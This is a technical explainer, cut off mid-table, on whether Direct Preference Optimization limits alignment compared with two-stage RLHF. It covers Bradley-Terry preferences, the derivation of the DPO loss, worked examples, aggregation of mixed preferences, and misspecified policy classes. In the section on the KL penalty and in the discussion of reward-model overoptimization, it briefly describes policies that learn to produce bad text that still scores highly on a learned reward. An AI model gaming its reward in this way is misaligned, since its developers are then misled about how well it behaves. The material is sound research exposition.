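# Does Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) limit how well a model can be aligned, compared with full RLHF?

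## What do RLHF and DPO each do, and what would it mean for DPO to set a limit?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO) both train a language model on human judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers apply them late in training, when the model already writes fluent text but does not reliably do what its users want. RLHF has two stages. Developers first train a separate network to score answers roughly as people would, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains the language model on the same judgements in a single stage, without the scoring network or reinforcement learning. The paper describes RLHF as complex and often unstable. DPO is much simpler and cheaper to run, but researchers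 disagree about whether the simplification makes the finished model behave worse.

Some writers count DPO as a kind of RLHF. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses "RLHF" only for the two-stage method, and comparing RLHF with DPO requires that narrower sense.

### Policies and preferences

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y$, written $\pi(y|x)$, is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each available action, and here the action is the response. Developers normally begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate answers that people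 have written. Preference training starts from this fine-tuned model. Developers also keep a fixed copy as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, to measure how far later training moves the model.

Preference training uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline. The rejected one advises the student to say he was busy and let the professor deal with it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt for InstructGPT, the OpenAI models whose training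 became the standard recipe. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The contractors agreed about 73% of the time, so the labels were informative but far from unanimous.

To learn from noisy choices, one needs an assumption about how they arise. Both methods in their standard form use the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that each response has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the difference:

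$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the better response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Only differences count, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt changes no prediction. This strong assumption rules out circular preferences. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, consider it unreasonable when the choices come from many raters with different tastes, though they adopt it for most of their analysis. RLHF and DPO share the assumption, so its failure is a problem for both.

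### The two stages of RLHF

The reward model usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. Developers replace the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number for the whole response. They then use maximum-likelihood estimation to adjust the network so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula, which amounts to logistic regression on differences in score. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train policies with up to 175 billion. When they tested how well such models generalise, the models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by labellers whose data they had been trained on and 70% of those made by other labellers, which is close to the rate at which the labellers agreed with each other.

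In the second stage the reward model is frozen and the policy learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The left-hand term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The right-hand term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy. KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of $\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge, and the constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained only on certain kinds of responses. Its scores are unreliable for responses very different from these, and a policy trained hard to maximize unreliable scores tends to produce bad text that still scores well.

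The usual algorithm for this stage has been proximal policy optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value function, estimates at each token what score to expect. PPO raises the probability of tokens that led to a higher score than estimated and lowers the probability of those that led to a lower one. It also clips each update to discourage large changes based on noisy scores. With a clipping range of 20%, for instance, raising a successful token's probability by more than a fifth in one round doesn't improve the objective any further. The updated policy then writes new responses, and the process repeats. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a later algorithm, replaces the value function by drawing several responses to each prompt and comparing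 each score with the group's average.

No person looks at any of these new responses. Human judgements are used once, to train the reward model, which then scores the new responses by extrapolating from those judgements.

### DPO as a fit of the policy itself

In DPO the policy does the work of the reward model. The score of a response, its implicit reward, is $\beta$ times the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. A response that training has made more likely has a positive implicit reward, and one that training has made less likely has a negative one. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. For a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ the loss is

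$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

The score looks arbitrary, but it follows by algebra from the RLHF objective above.

A small $\beta$ allows the policy to move far from the reference, just as a light penalty does in RLHF. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one. With $\beta = 1$, the implicit rewards differ by the logarithm of 4, about 1.39, and the formula predicts that people will prefer the chosen response 80% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same change yields a prediction of only 53%. To reach 80%, the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's would have to grow by a factor of about a million. For two responses of a hundred tokens each, this means raising the probability of each token in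 the chosen response by about 7% on average and lowering it by about 7% in the rejected one.

Standard DPO is offline, meaning it learns from a fixed set of comparisons and the policy generates no text during training. This accounts for much of the saving in computing resources over RLHF. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) count four models that classic RLHF must hold in memory at once (the policy, the reference, the reward model and the value function), compared with two for DPO.

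Swamy and colleagues show that the reward model in RLHF and the policy in DPO are both fitted by maximum likelihood, to the same pairs and with the same logistic loss. The contrast is therefore not reinforcement learning against maximum likelihood. The difference is that RLHF fits a network that reads a complete response and returns one number, whereas DPO fits a network whose score is a sum of token log-probabilities. DPO thus retains a reward model of a kind in the ratio between the policy and its reference, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also stresses.

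A reward model can lose some of the information in the human comparisons, but it cannot add to it, by a standard theorem of information theory called the data processing inequality. Sampling from the policy doesn't create any new human judgement either. So if RLHF produces better models than DPO, which trains on the comparisons directly, something about RLHF's extra steps must make up for any information lost.

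### What DPO removes

DPO takes three things out of the RLHF procedure at one stroke:

1. The explicit reward model, a separate network that can give a score to responses nobody has judged.
2. Training on fresh samples, that is, on responses the current policy has just produced.
3. The reinforcement learning optimiser, such as PPO or GRPO, with its repeated updates from sampled scores.

When offline DPO does worse than PPO in an experiment, the cause may be the loss of any one of these or of several together, and the remedy would depend on which. If the missing samples were the cause, one could keep the DPO loss and train on new responses. In this method, called online DPO, the current policy writes two or more responses to a prompt, a judge (often a reward model, but possibly a person) picks a winner and a loser, and the policy is trained on that pair with the usual loss. *Ultra-DPO* (He,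 Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents another hybrid, which adds to the DPO loss a reinforcement learning term in which the policy's own implicit reward scores its fresh responses.

| Method | Explicit reward model | Fresh samples | Reinforcement learning optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO or GRPO | yes | yes | yes |
| Online DPO, reward model as judge | yes | yes | no |
| Online DPO, people as judges | no | yes | no |
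| Ultra-DPO (He and colleagues) | no | yes | in part |
| Offline DPO | no | no | no |

Such hybrids make controlled comparisons possible. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise text with offline and online DPO, using the same loss and settings. In the online runs, the policy wrote 25 responses to each prompt, and a reward model trained on the original comparisons picked the best and worst. The online models did clearly better. Neither set of runs used PPO, so the reinforcement learning optimiser cannot have caused the gap. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, also held the loss fixed, using a close relative of DPO called IPO, and found that the online versions did better. But in both experiments the online models had a separate judge as well as fresh samples, and the main comparison cannot separate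 the effects of the two.

DPO doesn't necessarily lose something with every part of RLHF it removes. He and colleagues describe the choice between the two methods as a trade-off. DPO learns from human labels, but on responses that the current policy may no longer produce. RLHF learns from responses the current policy does produce, but its labels come from a reward model that may be wrong about them. In their runs, DPO had higher win rates than GRPO as long as both policies stayed close to the reference policy.

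### Three senses of a limit

Whether DPO limits alignment depends on how we measure success. Shi and colleagues use the RLHF objective, but replace the learned reward with a true reward $r^\star$, the one that generates people's preferences. A policy's score is the true reward of its responses minus a penalty for distance from the reference policy. A limit is then a shortfall from the best policy's score, which can arise in three different ways.

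A limit may lie in the loss function. Suppose the developer has unlimited comparisons and an optimiser that always finds the minimum, a setting Shi and colleagues call exact optimisation. If the policy that minimises the DPO loss is still worse than the best one the network could represent, no amount of data or computing will close the gap. Shi and colleagues' results in this setting depend on whether each class of models is realisable, meaning that it contains the true answer, or misspecified, meaning that it does not. A policy network too small to represent the ideal policy is misspecified, and so is a reward model too crude to represent what people want.

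A method may also be limited by how much data it needs. Two methods can lead to the same result but need very different numbers of comparisons to get close to it. The InstructGPT reward model learned from rankings on about 33,000 prompts, a tiny sample of what users might ask. A method that needs ten times as many comparisons for the same result is worse in practice at any realistic budget, even if its loss function doesn't prevent it from reaching that result. A developer who can afford more labels can close the gap.

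Finally, a limit could concern what real training runs achieve, which depends on when they stop, the learning rate, the value of $\beta$, and how carefully people choose these settings. Swamy and colleagues spent a long time tuning offline DPO and got scores well above those in earlier work, so at least some of the poor results in the literature probably reflect poor settings. Their online models still scored higher. Tang and colleagues searched over settings for the offline method but used one fixed configuration for the online method, which makes the online advantage more convincing. However, they compared the methods at equal KL divergence from the reference model, not at equal compute, where DPO has its main advantage.

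Evidence about one kind of limit is weak evidence about another. Even if RLHF and DPO provably share an optimum under ideal conditions, DPO could still lose every benchmark. If DPO does lose a benchmark, tuning may fix it. Some limits come from the preference data and affect both methods. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure aligned the model to the preferences of about 40 contractors and the researchers who instructed them, and a model trained with DPO on the same comparisons would inherit the same bias.

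### How researchers score alignment

Nobody can observe the true reward of a human population, so experiments rely on stand-ins, such as simulated annotators. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues used a reward model of 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller reward models on those labels. Because the gold model can score any response, an experimenter can see when a policy's training score diverges from its gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the same design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues tested their theory this way on a small scale, with a 774-million-parameter policy and a harmlessness model as the true reward. The simulation is less realistic than human labeling because Gao's simulated annotator always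 picks the response with the higher gold score, while people agree with each other only 73% of the time.

The most common measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. The judge can be a person or another language model. Ouyang and colleagues used human labellers, who preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 on 85% of prompts, while Swamy and colleagues used a language model in their summarisation experiments. A win rate is relative to a particular opponent, so figures from papers with different opponents cannot be compared. The DPO loss does not measure win rate. In experiments by He and colleagues, the policy kept getting better at telling chosen from rejected responses in unseen pairs as DPO training went on, while its win rate rose and then fell.

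Safety tests measure particular faults. Ouyang and colleagues tested truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and toxicity with prompts that tend to draw out abusive text. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, and it produced about a quarter fewer toxic responses when the prompt asked it to be respectful. It did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias, even though labellers preferred it to GPT-3 by a wide margin.

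## Why do the two methods have the same ideal solution on paper?

Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss from the RLHF objective by solving it algebraically and rearranging the solution to eliminate the reward. If every step holds, exactly minimising the DPO loss gives the same policy that RLHF would reach with a perfect optimiser.

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

Since the KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, the RLHF objective for a single prompt fits inside one average:

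$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} \right]$$

Dividing by $\beta$ and flipping the sign gives an equivalent minimisation, with the reward moved inside the logarithm:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}} \right]$$

The denominator is the response's reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. These products do not add up to one, so they are not yet probabilities. Their sum over all responses is the normalising constant $Z(x)$, and dividing by it produces a proper distribution:

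$$\pi^\star(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise can be written as $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^\star) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^\star$ and positive otherwise. So $\pi^\star$ is the only optimal policy, whatever the reward function. It is the reference policy with probability shifted towards high-reward responses, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the shift larger.

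This formula does not yet give a practical training method, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ responses of a hundred tokens. RLHF gets round the problem by using reinforcement learning to approach $\pi^\star$ through sampling. DPO gets round it by reading the formula backwards, from the policy to the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

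$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^\star(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The troublesome last term is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^\star(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^\star(y_2|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)}\right)$$

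The right-hand side contains neither the reward nor $Z(x)$. Replacing $\pi^\star$ with the policy being trained, $y_1$ with the chosen response and $y_2$ with the rejected one, then taking the negative logarithm of this probability, gives the DPO loss stated earlier.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that a log-ratio of probabilities can express every reward that people could have, up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. Adding such an amount to a reward function changes neither the choices it predicts nor its ideal policy. Each family of reward functions that differ only in this way contains exactly one member of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, provided that $\beta$ is positive and the reference policy gives every response some probability. The proof also assumes a policy that can assign any probability to any response, which no finite network can do.

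### A worked example with three responses

In the earlier example of the student with a late assignment, suppose only three replies are possible: a plain apology, an apology that proposes a new deadline, and an excuse. The table uses $\beta = 1$.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × $e^{\text{reward}}$ | Ideal probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
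| Plain apology | 0.5 | 1 | 1.36 | 0.36 | −0.33 |
| Apology with deadline | 0.3 | 2 | 2.22 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Excuse | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.33 |

The products add up to $Z = 3.78$, and dividing each product by this sum gives the ideal probabilities. Each implicit reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the ideal probability to the reference probability. All three implicit rewards are 1.33 lower than the true rewards, and 1.33 is the logarithm of 3.78. Because the shift is the same for every reply, the differences between rewards don't change, and the deadline reply's reward is still exactly 1 higher than the plain apology's.

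The ideal policy does not always give the best reply, because the added KL penalty would outweigh the extra reward. Its average reward is 1.53 and its KL divergence is 0.21, which gives a score of 1.33. Staying at the reference policy would score 1.10, and always proposing a deadline would score 0.80. With $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty almost vanishes, and the ideal policy proposes a deadline more than 99.9% of the time. With $\beta = 10$ it stays close to the reference, with probabilities of about 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18.

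DPO reaches the same policy without being given the rewards. It is trained only on people's choices, which favor the deadline reply over the plain apology 73% of the time and over the excuse 88% of the time. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so all implicit rewards are zero and the formula predicts 50% for every pair. Each recorded choice then pushes the implicit reward of the chosen reply up and that of the rejected one down. The push is proportional to the probability that the current implicit rewards give to the opposite choice.

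The pushes balance once the deadline reply leads the plain apology by 1, because the 73% of choices in its favour each carry a weight of 0.27 and the 27% against it each carry a weight of 0.73. That lead makes the deadline reply $(0.3/0.5) \times e \approx 1.63$ times as probable as the plain apology. The same calculation makes the excuse 0.15 times as probable as the plain apology. The three probabilities must add up to one, so they are 0.36 for the plain apology, 0.59 for the deadline reply and 0.05 for the excuse.

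### When the equivalence is exact

The example assumed that the policy could take any values and that comparisons were unlimited. Swamy and colleagues prove an equivalence that also covers restricted networks and finite data. Their first theorem leaves out the reference policy and instead rewards randomness in the policy's responses. In this setting, RLHF and direct maximum likelihood give the same policy if both optimise exactly and the reward network can express the same set of scoring functions as the policy network, whose scores are sums of token log-probabilities.

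Both methods minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so they arrive at the same scores. Among the policies the network can represent, reinforcement learning then looks for the one closest in KL divergence to the ideal policy for those scores. But the scores are already the log-probabilities of a policy the network can represent, so reinforcement learning returns that same policy. This principle is called the invariance of maximum likelihood under reparameterisation. For example, someone who estimates the area of a square from noisy measurements and takes the square root gets the same answer as someone who estimates the side directly.

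Swamy and colleagues' second theorem adds back the reference policy, so it covers DPO itself, but it needs an additional condition. To turn a policy whose plain log-probabilities fit the comparisons into one whose log-ratios fit them, one has to multiply its probabilities by those of the reference policy, and the network may not be able to produce the resulting distribution. They therefore assume that the network can produce the best-fitting policies both with and without the reference.

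The theorems hold for any number of comparisons, however poorly those comparisons cover the possible responses. They guarantee that the two methods agree, but not that either learns a good policy. From a small or skewed dataset, both would learn the same bad policy. Shi and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, both methods attain the best possible value if the reward class contains the true reward and the policy class contains the ideal policy, even if the two classes don't match.

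The finite-data version also relies on each loss having a single minimum, which Swamy and colleagues assume for simplicity. When many solutions fit equally well, the argument applies to the whole set of best solutions but doesn't determine which one a training run will find. Two runs could end at policies that agree on every recorded pair and behave differently elsewhere. Sometimes no finite solution exists. If one response wins every comparison, the fit keeps improving as the gap between its score and the others' grows without limit, so the outcome depends on when training stops.

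### Why a reward model cannot add information

Swamy and colleagues also appeal to the data processing inequality, by which a reward model can lose information about people's preferences but not add any. This argument does not depend on matching classes. If $P$ stands for the true preferences, $\mathcal{D}$ for the comparisons and $\hat r$ for the reward model fitted to them, then

$$I(P;\, \hat r) \;\le\; I(P;\, \mathcal{D})$$

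where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. DPO has access to $\mathcal{D}$ itself. Swamy and colleagues add that RLHF's fresh samples, whose labels come from $\hat r$, are not strictly necessary even for the optimisation. Given the reward model and unlimited computing power, one could calculate the ideal policy directly.

On this argument alone, RLHF should do no better than DPO, and possibly worse. But the result applies only when the reward model learns from the same comparisons as the policy. A reward model trained on extra comparisons, or built from a stronger pretrained network, has information that the DPO run lacks. The inequality also doesn't measure how hard it is to extract the information. In an example from Swamy and colleagues, extra digits in a Sudoku puzzle add no information if the original ones already determine the answer,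 but they make the puzzle easier to solve. Their experiments test whether RLHF has a similar advantage.

### One reward for everyone

The argument so far assumes that a single Bradley-Terry reward describes the people who made the choices. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that DPO drops the separate reward model but still reduces pairwise comparisons to a score for each response.

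Scores cannot represent cyclic preferences, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C. Yet a population can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even when each member's preferences are consistent, which voting theory calls the Condorcet paradox. Suppose a third of users rank answers to a medical question, from best to worst, as short, detailed, cautious. Another third rank them detailed, cautious, short, and the rest rank them cautious, short, detailed. Two thirds of users then prefer short to detailed, two thirds prefer detailed to cautious, and two thirds prefer cautious to short. A single person can also have cyclic preferences, which according to Raheja and Pochhi happens when different qualities decide different comparisons.

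Given such data, maximum likelihood finds the closest approximation without cycles, as *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) explains. If all three pairs occur equally often, the best fit gives the three answers the same score, and both RLHF and DPO leave the reference policy unchanged. If the dataset contains no comparisons between short and cautious answers, the model fits the remaining comparisons perfectly but predicts that 80% of users would choose the short answer over the cautious one, when the true figure is 33%. So the learned reward depends on which pairs the developers chose to collect as well as on what people want.

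Replacing human labellers with language models does not remove the problem. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests a consequence of the Bradley-Terry model. If A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A's win rate against C should be at least as high as the higher of those two rates. Every combination of model and dataset in the study violated this rule by more than chance would explain.

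### What mixed preferences cost

Even without cycles, a single reward can misrepresent a mixed population, because a choice reveals little about how much a person cares. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the resulting loss in average utility. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model. The constant $\kappa$ sets how reliably choices follow utilities. If users pick a response with utility 0 over one with utility 1 in 1% of comparisons, $\kappa$ is about 4.6. A method's distortion is the average utility of the best permitted policy divided by the average utility of the policy the method learns, in the worst case over populations and with unlimited comparisons.

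Some distortion is unavoidable when each user supplies one anonymous comparison. In an example with $\kappa = 4.6$, 19% of users get a utility of 1 from one specialised response and nothing from the others. The remaining 81% get 0.1 from each of many generic responses and nothing from the specialised one. Users then split 50–50 on every pair of responses. The specialised response has 2.3 times the average utility of any other, but no method can identify it from the comparisons. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel because the logistic curve flattens out, so a tenfold difference in utility changes the choice probabilities by much less than tenfold.

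RLHF and DPO do worse than this unavoidable minimum, and in this model they do equally badly. Gölz and colleagues show that the change of variables from reward to policy works just as well when the comparisons come from a mixed population. Both methods fit the reward of an imaginary average user, and given the same KL weight they produce the same policy. The standard of comparison is Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't score responses individually. It trains a network to predict which of two responses people would prefer, then looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats more than half the time. In the cyclic example, with no KL limit, that policy would give each of the three answers a third of the time.

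| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best guarantee possible for any method | about $\kappa/2$ | about $\kappa/2$ |
| Nash learning | about $\kappa/2$ | about $\kappa/2$ |
| RLHF and DPO | at least about $\kappa$, at most of order $\kappa^2$ | can grow exponentially with $\kappa$ |

These are approximations for large $\kappa$. At $\kappa = 4.6$, the exact guarantee for Nash learning is 2.34, so users get at least 43% of the best attainable average utility.

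The exponential entry comes from a population that Gölz and colleagues construct, illustrated here with numbers for $\kappa = 4.6$. Suppose 96% of users get a utility of 1 from a popular response, 0.22 from a passable one and 0 from a niche one. The other 4% get 1 from the niche response and 0 from the other two. The popular response appears in the comparisons hundreds of times as often as the other two, so their rewards depend almost entirely on how often they beat it. The niche response beats it 4.9% of the time and the passable one 4.6%, so the niche response gets a higher reward than the passable one.

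Now suppose the reference policy almost never produces the popular response, and the KL limit keeps it rare. This leaves mainly the other two responses, and both RLHF and DPO favour the niche one, even though its average utility is 0.04, against 0.21 for the passable one. In a direct comparison, 70% of users would choose the passable response, but the data contain too few of these comparisons to affect the fit.

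Nash learning avoids this problem because its policy must win at least half the time against every permitted alternative, including the one with the highest average utility. This guarantees a minimum level for its own utility. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) confirms that the guarantee also holds when a KL penalty replaces the hard limit, as long as the policy is compared with policies no further from the reference than it is.

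The niche-response example relies on comparisons between responses very different from those the reference policy writes. Developers often draw their comparisons from the reference policy itself. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion can reach about $\kappa$ in that case, but leave open how much larger it can get. Their bounds are for the worst possible populations, not typical ones, and they treat each prompt separately, with a policy free to take any form. In an experiment cited by Zeng and colleagues, Nash learning won 59.8% of comparisons with RLHF on a summarisation task, but it is harder to train because it has to find the balance point of a game between two policies instead of maximising a fixed reward.

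A method can also do better if it has information about who is asking. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that the Nash guarantee covers the average user and may leave particular groups badly served. They train a policy that can respond differently to different, possibly overlapping groups. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08 under this policy, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. Standard RLHF fits one reward to everyone's comparisons, so it has no more information about such differences than DPO does.

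### Conditions that could separate the methods

A failure of the Bradley-Terry assumption therefore gives no reason by itself to choose one method over the other. For the two methods to produce different policies from the same comparisons, at least one of these conditions has to fail:

- **Matching classes.** The reward network and the policy network can express the same scores. A reward model much smaller than the policy, as in InstructGPT, may break this condition.
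- **A representable ideal.** The policy network can produce the policy that best fits the comparisons. Where it cannot, Shi and colleagues show that DPO can end up with a worse policy than RLHF, even with unlimited data.
- **A unique, finite best fit.** The comparisons determine one solution. With sparse data many solutions tie, and each method may favour a different one.
- **Exact optimisation.** Both training runs reach the minimum of their loss. Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimum, whereas PPO applies the penalty throughout training.
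- **A reference policy that covers the data.** Every response in the comparisons has a reasonable probability under the reference policy. If another model wrote the responses, some of those probabilities may be tiny, and the implicit reward becomes unreliable there.

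## What happens when the model cannot represent the ideal policy?

The largest language models have about $10^{12}$ parameters, far fewer than the $10^{470}$ possible hundred-token responses, so strictly speaking every real policy class is misspecified.

When the network cannot represent the ideal policy, RLHF selects the policy with the highest reward, net of the KL penalty, among those it can represent. DPO instead selects the one whose implicit rewards best predict the choices in the preference data, which may not be the one that produces the best responses.

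### DPO as a projection

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what the DPO loss does in this situation. They assume unlimited comparisons, made by people who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of implicit rewards that the policy network can produce. DPO then ends at

$$\hat r_{\text{DPO}} = \arg\min_{\hat r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{y,\,y'} n_{y,y'}\; d_{\text{KL}}\big(P^\star(y \succ y') \,\big\|\, P_{\hat r}(y \succ y')\big)$$

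where $n_{y,y'}$ is the number of times the dataset compares the two responses. $P^\star$ is the true chance that people prefer the one to the other, $P_{\hat r}$ is the chance that the implicit reward predicts, and $d_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the two.

Geometrically, this is a projection. The true reward is a point in a space with one dimension for each response. The implicit rewards form a surface of much lower dimension in that space, and DPO finds the point on the surface closest to the true reward. If the true reward lies on the surface, the distance is zero and the counts $n_{y,y'}$ don't matter. Otherwise, some predictions have to be wrong, and DPO predicts the comparisons with high counts well at the expense of those with low counts.

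The reward model in RLHF minimises the same sum over the functions it can represent, so it has the same weakness if it cannot represent the true reward. The two methods give different results when only one of the two networks can represent its target, which is the true reward for the reward model and the ideal policy for the DPO model.

### Three replies and one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses whose rewards are 1, 2 and 0. These happen to be the rewards of the plain apology, the apology with a deadline and the excuse in the earlier example, so the same names will do here. The reference policy now gives each reply a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter $t$, and its probabilities for the three replies are proportional to

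$$\big(e^{t},\; e^{-t},\; 1\big)$$

Raising $t$ moves probability from the deadline reply to the plain apology. The excuse's probability is always the geometric mean of the other two, so no value of $t$ makes both apologies more likely than the excuse. The ideal policy with $\beta = 5$ does make both more likely, with probabilities of 0.33 for the plain apology, 0.40 for the deadline reply and 0.27 for the excuse.

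Up to a constant, the implicit rewards are $5t$ for the plain apology, $-5t$ for the deadline reply and 0 for the excuse. Suppose that nearly all the comparisons are between the plain apology and the excuse. People choose the plain apology 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1, so DPO sets $5t = 1$, or $t = 0.2$. This also gives the deadline reply an implicit reward of −1, the lowest of the three. The policy's probabilities become 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33, and its expected reward falls from 1 to 0.94. This happens even though every comparison follows the true reward and the few that involve the deadline reply favour it.

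For RLHF, suppose the reward model has a separate score for each reply. With unlimited data, even a tiny share of comparisons involving the deadline reply is enough for it to recover the true rewards. The second stage then has to choose $t$. Near $t = 0$ the expected reward is about $1 - t/3$ and the KL divergence is about $t^2/3$, so RLHF maximises

$$1 - \frac{t}{3} - 5 \cdot \frac{t^2}{3}$$

The expected reward peaks at 1.035, when $t = -0.1$. (Without the approximation, it peaks at 1.04, when $t = -0.11$.) Given the true reward and an exact optimiser, RLHF cannot end with a lower expected reward than the reference policy, because the reference policy is always among the policies the optimiser searches over.

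Other comparison counts move DPO elsewhere, although the true reward, the policy class and $\beta = 5$ stay the same:

| Comparisons in the dataset | DPO's $t$ | Expected reward | Expected reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost all plain apology against excuse | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 50 plain against excuse, 5 of each other pair | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| All three pairs equally often | −0.09 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
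| Almost all plain apology against deadline | −0.10 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| Almost all deadline against excuse | −0.40 | 1.16 | 0.90 |
| *RLHF with the true reward* | −0.11 | 1.04 | 1.02 |

The reference policy scores 1 on both measures. DPO moves the policy in the wrong direction when comparisons between the plain reply and the excuse are more than about 3.6 times as common as each of the other two pairs, assuming those two are equally common. If most comparisons are between the deadline reply and the excuse, DPO moves the policy in the right direction but too far. The expected reward is then the highest in the table, but the KL penalty is larger than the gain in reward.

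Gopalan and colleagues ran the example numerically, and their figures correspond to $\beta = 1$. With counts of 50, 5 and 5, DPO ended at $t = 0.40$ with an expected reward of 0.895. With equal counts, it ended at $t = -0.43$ with an expected reward of 1.17. On the unbalanced data, the expected reward also fell below its starting value, to 0.97, under IPO, the relative of DPO that Tang and colleagues used.

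Equal counts do not always help. If the reference policy starts at $t = 2$, it gives the plain apology 87% of the time and the deadline reply less than 2%. Equal counts again lower $t$, but now the excuse gains more probability than the deadline reply does. With $\beta = 1$, the expected reward drops from 0.90 to 0.87. A developer would already need to know the true reward to choose safe counts. In a talk on the same result, *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, Gopalan (2025) says that such failures are hard to anticipate because they depend on the preference data.

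### Which of the two networks is too weak?

The example paired an adequate reward model with an inadequate policy. Shi and colleagues consider all four combinations of adequate and inadequate reward models and policies, again assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation. They measure success by true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not |
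|---|---|---|
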